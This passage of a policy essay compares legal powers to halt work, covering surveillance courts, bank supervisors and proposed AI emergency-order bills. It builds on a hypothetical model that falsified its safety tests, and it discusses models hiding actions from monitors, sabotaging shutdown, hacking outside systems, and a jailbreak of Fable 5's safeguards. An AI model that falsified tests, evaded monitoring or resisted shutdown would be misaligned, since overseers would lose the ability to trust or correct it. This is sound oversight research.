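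Inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 that year and concluded that it had brought the system into line, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. The only refusal the report records for MI5's interception and hacking warrants was unrelated to the faulty system. MI5 had collected nothing under a warrant but wanted to renew it in case the suspect left custody. The commissioner judged that the renewal was for administrative convenience and refused it.

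So Fulford changed MI5's conduct without stopping its work. The October 2018 paper is good evidence that the approval power helped, because it shows that senior officials were worried about losing warrants months before Fulford knew of the problem. But the same worry gave them a reason to keep quiet. MI5 sent its letter thirteen months after the management board understood the problem, whereas the US Justice Department reported the alert list six days after hearing of it. The department's lawyers probably moved faster because they worked outside the NSA and answered to the court for the accuracy of what they filed.

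Ministers did worse in their half of the arrangement. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the tribunal found that MI5 held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. For more than two years of that period, successive Home Secretaries approved warrants unlawfully, because they had seen signs of the problem and failed to make adequate inquiries.

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) says that Britain's judicial commissioners refused few applications in 2023. It counts almost 360,000 authorisations for all kinds of surveillance that year, most of which never go to a judicial commissioner. The threat of refusal mattered in the MI5 and internet records cases, though neither would be counted as a refusal, which partly answers critics who see such figures as evidence of a rubber stamp.

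### Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Canada

Several other democracies let a cleared body make binding decisions about secret surveillance.

| Country | Body | Binding power | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | G10 Commission; Independent Control Council (since 2022) | The commission must approve interception by the intelligence services, and the ministry must end any it finds unlawful or unnecessary. The council approves much foreign surveillance in advance. | Decisions in individual cases are secret |
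| Belgium | Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee | Can end an intrusive method already in use, ban use of the results and order their destruction | Annual reports count orders ending methods in whole or in part |
| Netherlands | TIB, which reviews permissions in advance; CTIVD, which reviews operations | A minister's permission lapses if TIB finds it unlawful. Since 2024 CTIVD can stop certain cyber operations. | TIB has reported refusals; in 2022 CTIVD ordered the destruction of five bulk datasets after a complaint |
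| Canada | Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge | Certain ministerial authorisations take effect only if the commissioner approves them | Has approved some authorisations only in part |

The Belgian committee comes closest to a true halt order, since it can end a method after it has begun. Most of the other powers depend on approving the work beforehand, which works only if the overseer sees enough to judge it. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court dismissed the G10 Commission's suit for the list of search terms that the NSA had given to German intelligence, ruling that the commission was not entitled to bring the case. The commission therefore had to go on approving surveillance without the list.

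All these bodies exist mainly to protect privacy, and their members are mostly lawyers and judges. They would examine an AI system if it processed intercepted messages, but probably not if it only wrote code and trained other models.

### The nuclear safety board can only recommend

A panel of engineers might seem better suited to AI. The United States has a cleared one, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The President appoints up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's consent. They have almost everything that Rockefeller lacked in 2003. Their technical staff can read classified documents and work alongside the operators at the main sites, and the board can summon witnesses.

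But the board cannot close a plant. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject each one and give reasons for a rejection. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the recommendation goes to the President, who decides whether to accept it.

Energy secretaries must answer the board's recommendations in public, which gives the board influence, and they have accepted most of them. They have less reason to accept a recommendation when stopping work would delay weapons production. In June 2013 the director of the Los Alamos laboratory suspended most work in its main plutonium building because of weak precautions against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The board had raised concerns about those precautions, but only the laboratory and the department could stop the work. In 2018 the department issued an order that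 narrowed the board's access to its sites and documents, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a civilian reactor to shut down because the reactor needs a licence from the commission, whereas the weapons plants need no licence from the safety board. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. It stayed shut for two years.

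### How bank supervisors stop a private firm

Bank supervision is the closest working model for overseeing a private AI company. Three federal agencies share most of the work: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Federal Reserve. Their examiners read a bank's internal records and interview its staff, and they are present at the largest banks all year. Their findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them.

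Examiners usually begin by telling the bank's directors to fix a problem, in a notice called a "matter requiring attention". If that fails, or the problem is serious, the agency can bring formal charges and seek a cease-and-desist order. The bank is entitled to a hearing first, and a contested case can take many months, but banks usually consent to the order.

In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order if it has issued formal charges and concludes that the conduct is likely to do serious damage before the case ends, for example by making the bank insolvent or harming its depositors. The order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend, limit or cancel it, but must obey in the meantime. Agencies have used this power against banks that resisted. Hatfield's ruling in *Memorandum and Order* concerns a temporary order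 that the FDIC issued on 28 May 1986, which its recipients sued to block on 13 June.

The agency can also issue a temporary order when a bank's books are so incomplete or inaccurate that examiners cannot determine its financial condition. The order can stop the activity that caused the problem or require the bank to correct the books. The regulator of the government-backed mortgage companies has a similar power. Under *12 USC 4632*, its order over inaccurate books can end early if the regulator determines that they are now accurate.

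The agencies must publish their final orders, but may delay for a reasonable time if publication would seriously threaten the bank's safety. The public learns that the agency has intervened and roughly why, but the examination report behind the order stays confidential. Similarly limited disclosure would suit a case in which an AI safety test was falsified.

The agencies back these orders with a threat to the bank's existence. The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, and *12 U.S.C. 1818* (2018) then requires the bank to tell every depositor, few of whom would leave their money there. The agencies can also remove individual managers and ban them from banking, which gives those managers a personal reason to comply.

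Supervisors do not always use these powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding supervisory warnings, and examiners had known about some of its weaknesses for more than a year. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. A cleared overseer with a strong halt power could also act too slowly, especially if stopping the work was expensive and the danger was uncertain.

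The agencies have also just narrowed one of the main triggers for their orders. The OCC and FDIC's rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), took effect on 2 November. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that a practice now counts as unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and either has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or poses a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The change gives banks more certainty about what can get them into trouble, but supervisors may have to wait until they can show likely financial damage.

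### Why the NSA, MI5 and banks complied

Neither secrecy nor a lack of technical staff prevented any of these overseers from stopping work, though the lack of staff left Walton badly informed. Unlike the nuclear safety board, they could take away something the work needed. Without a court order, the telephone companies had no duty to supply records in bulk. MI5 could not lawfully intercept calls without a warrant, and a bank could not keep its depositors without insurance. The surveillance agencies' permissions also expired regularly, so the overseer could raise a problem at renewal without starting a dispute.

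The NSA had not always needed the court's permission, which complicates this explanation. It had collected telephone records for more than four years without that permission. But by 2006 the secret wiretapping had become public and customers were suing telephone companies for helping, so the companies had good reason to want a court order. An approval power over AI might similarly depend on suppliers, such as data centre owners, refusing to help a developer that lacked approval.

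### A renewable permission for the classified model

In version A, none of the bodies described here could stop the model. The surveillance court might be able to restrict the model's use of data collected under the court's orders, but a model doing AI research may not need such data.

Suppose instead that Congress had required the agency to seek a special court's permission for the programme every 90 days. The judge could adapt Walton's order of March 2009 after learning of the falsified tests. The agency would keep the model and its logs, and technical staff could run the model to investigate what had gone wrong. Researchers could use it only for particular tasks that the judge approved or in an emergency that threatened lives. To restore researchers' access, the agency would have to rerun the tests, show that its repairs worked, and explain under oath why the programme was worth the risk.

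The judge should not copy the part of Walton's order that let collection continue. Unlike stored telephone records, a successor that the model had helped to train could become more capable every week, so the order would have to cover that training too. Even if the judge did nothing, the permission would run out within 90 days, much sooner than Congress could normally cut off the money.

The judge would also need a way to find out that something is wrong. In the running example an overseer already knows about the falsification, whereas Walton had to wait for the government to tell him. Management in version A intends to carry on, so it has every reason not to mention the falsification when it applies for renewal. Both surveillance cases suggest giving the duty to inform the court to someone outside the programme, such as a Justice Department lawyer who must vouch for each application, and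 giving the court its own inspectors.

### A bank-style order against the company

In version B, a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers could bring charges and serve a temporary order suspending the model within days. The company would then have ten days to challenge the order in court. The trigger for inaccurate records would fit this case very well, because the supervisor would only need to prove that the test results were too unreliable for anyone to tell whether the model was dangerous. It would not have to prove the danger itself, which is the main difficulty for a state attorney general seeking an injunction. A trigger like the new definition of unsafe banking would be much harder to meet, since nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely such a model is to cause a disaster.

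A halt order would be harder to enforce against an AI developer than against a bank. A bank that defied its supervisor would risk its insurance and perhaps its charter, but an AI developer needs neither to use its own model on its own computers. The supervisor would have to rely on fines and on a court willing to enforce the order, and it would need some way to check that the model was off. The largest fines for banks are now roughly $2.5 million a day. At that rate, a company with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter would pay about 1.4 per cent of its revenue to keep the model running.

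## What current law lets officials stop inside an AI company

No American official has a bank examiner's powers over an AI developer, but the federal government has once used a letter to force a developer to switch off its newest models.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models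 off for all customers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer sues to overturn the directive |
| 26 June | The department lets "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
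| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The department used a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, so officials can quickly make an export subject to their approval.

The government did not publish its legal reasoning, but the leaked letter cites two grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

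The directive may have exceeded the department's authority. Export law covers the release of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who query Fable 5 never see its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests many members thought the law did not already cover it. The controls ended a week after the customer sued, so the court may never have to decide the question.

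The directive's legal basis was strongest for internal use, because staff who handle the weights probably do receive controlled technology (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But it restricted staff only by nationality, and Anthropic's American employees and permanent residents could still use both models. Even more oddly, the exemption of 26 June meant that for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, while the licence requirement still applied to Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

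The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack the researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but anyone with access to the other models could check them.

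Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only spoken evidence. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. In his 2009 order, by contrast, Judge Walton told the NSA exactly what it had done wrong and what it had to do to regain access. Anthropic had to negotiate instead. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and promised the government expanded early access to future models.

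In version B, where a company knows that its unreleased model has falsified its tests, an overseer could take the evidence to the Commerce Department. Officials would have to connect the falsification with national security, which would be fairly easy if the tests measured the model's ability to break into computers and much harder if they measured its honesty. Even under a directive, the company could keep the model running with American staff. Losing its foreign staff might still hurt it badly. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that such a rule could make developing frontier models illegal in practice, because so many foreigners work at the leading laboratories.

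### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter, gives no one the power to halt anything. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking ability. Developers may then volunteer such a model for review during the 30 days before they give it to outside partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the export controls of 12 June did not conflict with it.

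On 4 August, officials went through the unpublished framework for these reviews with the leading companies at the White House. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the job publicly.

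All that is known about internal use under the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on it. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that during the review a model would sit in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of a frontier model, which hardly any American rule does. But the limit might apply only to the copy that officials are testing, and the developer could then keep using its own.

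Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would be weak. It would last at most 30 days and apply only to developers that had volunteered. Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible, and by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

The government can get more by asking than the order suggests. In late June OpenAI agreed to give its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and it delayed the general release until 9 July. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to interrupt machines and AI systems, says OpenAI agreed under protest. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market, so the request must have been hard to refuse. But both episodes concerned access for customers and partners, and there is no sign that officials asked OpenAI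 to stop using GPT-5.6 itself.

If a reviewer discovered the falsified tests in version B, officials could ask the company to suspend the model and hint that refusing might lead to an export directive. But the company would first have to submit the model, and it is not required to do so if it keeps the model for its own research.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

Two state laws deal with internal use directly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both also make developers report confidentially on the risks of using their models internally.

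| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Risks from internal use | Summary, normally every three months | Summary, normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for staff who report | Yes, for those who work on safety risks | None in the Act itself |

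Kwon and Casper find the same weaknesses in both laws. Some duties depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. The laws also set no threshold for when a change to an internal model requires a new report before the next quarterly summary, even though a model that keeps learning could become considerably more dangerous in three months.

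SB 53's reporting rules fit version B surprisingly well. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A model that falsified ordinary safety results would probably meet the definition, unless the company could argue that the risk had not materially increased. The company would then have 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

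The Office of Emergency Services may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it cannot inspect the model, demand the test data or order the company to stop. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that honestly reported the falsification and kept using the model would not have broken the reporting rule.

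SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks is more promising. A framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If a developer's framework promised to suspend any model caught falsifying its tests, the developer would break the law by continuing to use that model. But developers write these promises themselves and can make them as vague as they like.

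New York came closer to a prohibition. The bill its legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted a developer's own use as deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The reports will go to the department that supervises New York's banks. Its staff are used to giving orders to private firms, but the Act does not empower them to give orders to AI developers.

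### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The strongest formal power belongs to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind on which chatbots and agents run. Under Article 93 it may require a developer to:

- comply with the Act's basic duties, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
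- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these measures "requests", but they are in effect halt orders, because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, it would be fewer days of current revenue, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year.

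The Commission also has better access to evidence than any American agency. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. Its scientific panel of independent experts, who are bound by confidentiality, can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panel can prompt an evaluation but cannot order anything, and it is about as close as Europe comes to a cleared overseer of AI companies.

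It is disputed whether any of this applies to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper think the Act suggests it often does. The Act covers AI systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use", and its rules for models apply once a developer builds the model into such a system. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks from both a model's development and its sale. On this reading, the main exception covers only systems made and used solely for scientific research and development.

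The opposite case rests on other parts of the Act. A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Recital 97, in the explanatory preamble, adds that a model should not count as being on the market if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The wording of Article 93 also supports this reading, because a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied to anyone.

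In version B, the argument would probably be about what "essential" means. A model that helps to train the company's next commercial product is arguably essential to that product. The company would answer that the model is a research tool. If the Commission won, its best option would be to use its power to require risk reduction, which, unlike the power to order withdrawal, does not depend on the model being on the market. It could then tell the company to suspend the model until someone had rerun the tests. The Commission would also need to show some connection between the model and the EU, and there might be none if only staff in San Francisco used it.

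Forlini reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026. The companies could also claim the research exemption for the tests behind those break-ins, but the Commission would be in a stronger position than in version B because the harm reached other organisations.

The EU AI Act does not cover Version A, the classified government programme, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission also has no authority over American agencies.

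### Seven instruments out of forty

The gaps in these laws are typical. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when work could resume. A different selection would change the total, but only a very different one would make stop requirements look common.

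A requirement about stopping may also oblige a company only to be able to stop. The EU AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. The button helps the person operating the system, but a company whose managers want to keep a model running can comply by installing it and never using it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would similarly have required developers to be capable of a full shutdown. An overseer needs the authority to order a shutdown as well as the company's ability to carry it out.

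Perez found no federal regime for stopping AI in the United States and no state AI law that grants the power to interrupt a running system. Officials have had to rely on powers from other laws, as the Commerce Department did in June. The conditions for using those powers were written for other problems, such as foreign espionage.

### Powers that companies grant

Companies can also voluntarily give someone the power to stop them. OpenAI has the strongest such arrangement on paper. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, consists of directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting the release of a model. The agreement makes this power harder to abolish than an ordinary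 company policy.

The explicit halt power applies to release, so it does not clearly cover version B. The committee has a broader remit over safety in development, and it could argue that a "safety measure" includes suspending a model that staff are using. Management could argue that the parties would have mentioned internal use in the agreement if they had meant to include it. The attorneys general might settle this by backing the committee, since OpenAI made the promise to them.

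The committee also has to hear about the problem, and its part-time directors depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

That report appeared on 29 September 2026, the day that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Signatories that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

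- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it plausibly extends to internal use. In version B, the internal team or the auditor should report the falsified tests to the board committee, which should then make sure management deals with them. Directors have authority over managers, so the committee might stop the model if a majority of the board supported it. This would be less likely at a company with a dominant shareholder, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who defy him.

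Nobody outside the company can enforce the Accord's commitments. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Sacks treated the signatures as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start". The text leaves open whether the commitments could later become law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions Trump's plan for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Unless Congress gives that board statutory powers, it will probably have no more authority over a company than the President's other advisers do.

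Amodei had made a more ambitious proposal earlier that month. His 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry should slow the improvement of its most capable models, with coordinated checkpoints as they reach new abilities. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction but thought the details needed work.

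Embedded evaluators would be much better informed than anyone else discussed here. With an employee's access, they could read the model's logs, rerun the tests themselves and talk to the engineers, so they might well discover the falsification in version B before any official did. But Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. An evaluator's contract would probably restrict even publishing.

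Under existing law, the evaluators' best option is probably to report the matter to California. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. But the law protects employees from retaliation, and an evaluator who works for another organisation might not qualify. The developer could also end the evaluator's access, and the state would have no power to act on the report.

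A developer could sign a contract that lets an evaluator suspend a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose such contracts as an intermediate step between voluntary publication and legislation, and note that banking supervision also began by agreement. A contract could let the evaluator halt internal use if tests turned out to have been falsified, a power that no American AI statute gives anyone. The developer would have to agree before it knew which of its models the evaluator would want to stop.

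## Proposed emergency orders against AI developers

A contract binds only a developer that signs it. Congress could instead create a power to halt any developer's work, and three texts written in 2026 propose this. Members of both parties introduced two of them as bills in the U.S. House on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The third is a draft that Anthropic was circulating privately in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, a federal judge would decide whether to order a halt.

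The two House bills would do little about version A, the classified government programme. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The Kill Switch Act covers only organisations that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, so it would not cover an agency running its own model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
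| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Internal use | Expressly covered | Unclear if the company has never offered the model to customers | Covers "use" as well as release |
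| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination for a provisional order, written finding for a final one | None stated | Commerce must persuade the judge, who owes it no deference |
| Duration | 45 days at most, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | Probably for the judge to set |
| Review | Hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Probably an ordinary appeal |
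| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; ten years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | At least the usual penalties for contempt of court |
| Conditions for resuming | Each order must state them | None | Probably for the judge to set |

### Provisional and final orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally have to hear the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait.

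The developer would have ten days to request a hearing before an officer the Secretary chose. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order and rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse 45 days after the developer received it or seven days after the ruling, whichever came first. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could be free of the order in a little over five weeks.

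To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written finding that set out the facts and the reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same evidence.

Each order would have to describe the dangerous conduct, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. The Secretary would have to lift the order if the developer met those conditions, and answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The export directive of June 2026 gave Anthropic none of these protections. The bill would also stop federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They could still cite a different ground, such as a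 foreign army's access to the technology, so the bill might not prevent another directive like the one in June.

The biggest gap in the bill's protections for developers is the delay before they can go to court. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a judge could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A bank that receives a temporary order has ten days to ask a court to block it, whereas an AI developer might have to wait more than six weeks before it could ask. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in revenue every 45 days, so an order against a company's main product could do severe damage before a judge saw the evidence. The Secretary could limit the harm by restricting only certain users or purposes, but the bill does not require this.

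Once an order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges applying this standard usually defer to an agency's technical judgement.

The order might stay secret for a while, because the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, with redactions. Within three days, the Secretary would have to send the order to the commerce and judiciary committees of each chamber of Congress, with a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary would not have to send it to the intelligence committees.

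### The Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would not have to predict a disaster. The Secretary could act after determining that one of four things had happened:

- A model sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.
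- A model did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

Only the last condition requires any harm. Officials can often establish from a company's logs whether a model hid something, whereas they would have to argue about whether it might one day kill 50 people. But the bill would give them no power over a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if it had not yet misbehaved.

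The Secretary could order any measure proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill is better than the FRONTIER Act at checking compliance. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or a similar review. But the bill has no rules for ending an order. A company that had fixed the problem might have to keep petitioning the Secretary or go to court to get its model back, although it could cite the requirement that orders be proportionate.

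The bill would also require developers to have the technical means to shut down their models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety group as saying that no current law guarantees this. Perez offers some evidence that this requirement matters. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority. These proportions depend on how accurately the models classified the incidents, but they suggest that a legal power to halt AI agents would often fail unless developers also had to build the technical means.

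### Should a judge decide?

Anthropic's draft set off a dispute about who should hold the power to issue emergency orders. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk justifying an order would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models from time to time. Developers could pay the evaluators if payment did not depend on the results.

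Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the department would have to petition a judge in Washington to block a model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Safety advocates objected that the government would seldom win. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Under the draft, the judge must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the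 advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Calvin's complaint may be slightly overstated, because a judge weighing these harms in a case about a threat to more than 50 people would be unlikely to overlook the threat. But the wording could tip a close case towards the developer, because the harm from switching off a popular product is easy to document and the danger is often a matter of expert opinion.

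The critics also distrust the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require evaluators to prove their independence to get a licence, and the government could revoke it for poor work.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the use of a court. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

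Some critics give this argument too little weight. The government had acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, through the export directive and the supply-chain designation, and a federal judge had found that part of the designation was retaliation for the company's speech. Hashim thinks the draft reflects a company protecting itself from a capricious executive branch. That may well be the motive, but other developers could face the same treatment, and a Commerce Secretary whom the President can fire at will is poorly placed to resist.

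Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power, but still thinks the model should be taken offline before anyone argues about it. He notes that workplace hazards do limited damage, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He also argues that Cimino's comparison to workplace safety law supports acting first, because that law lets the Labor Secretary ask a court for a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the hazard can stop before the employer has been heard.

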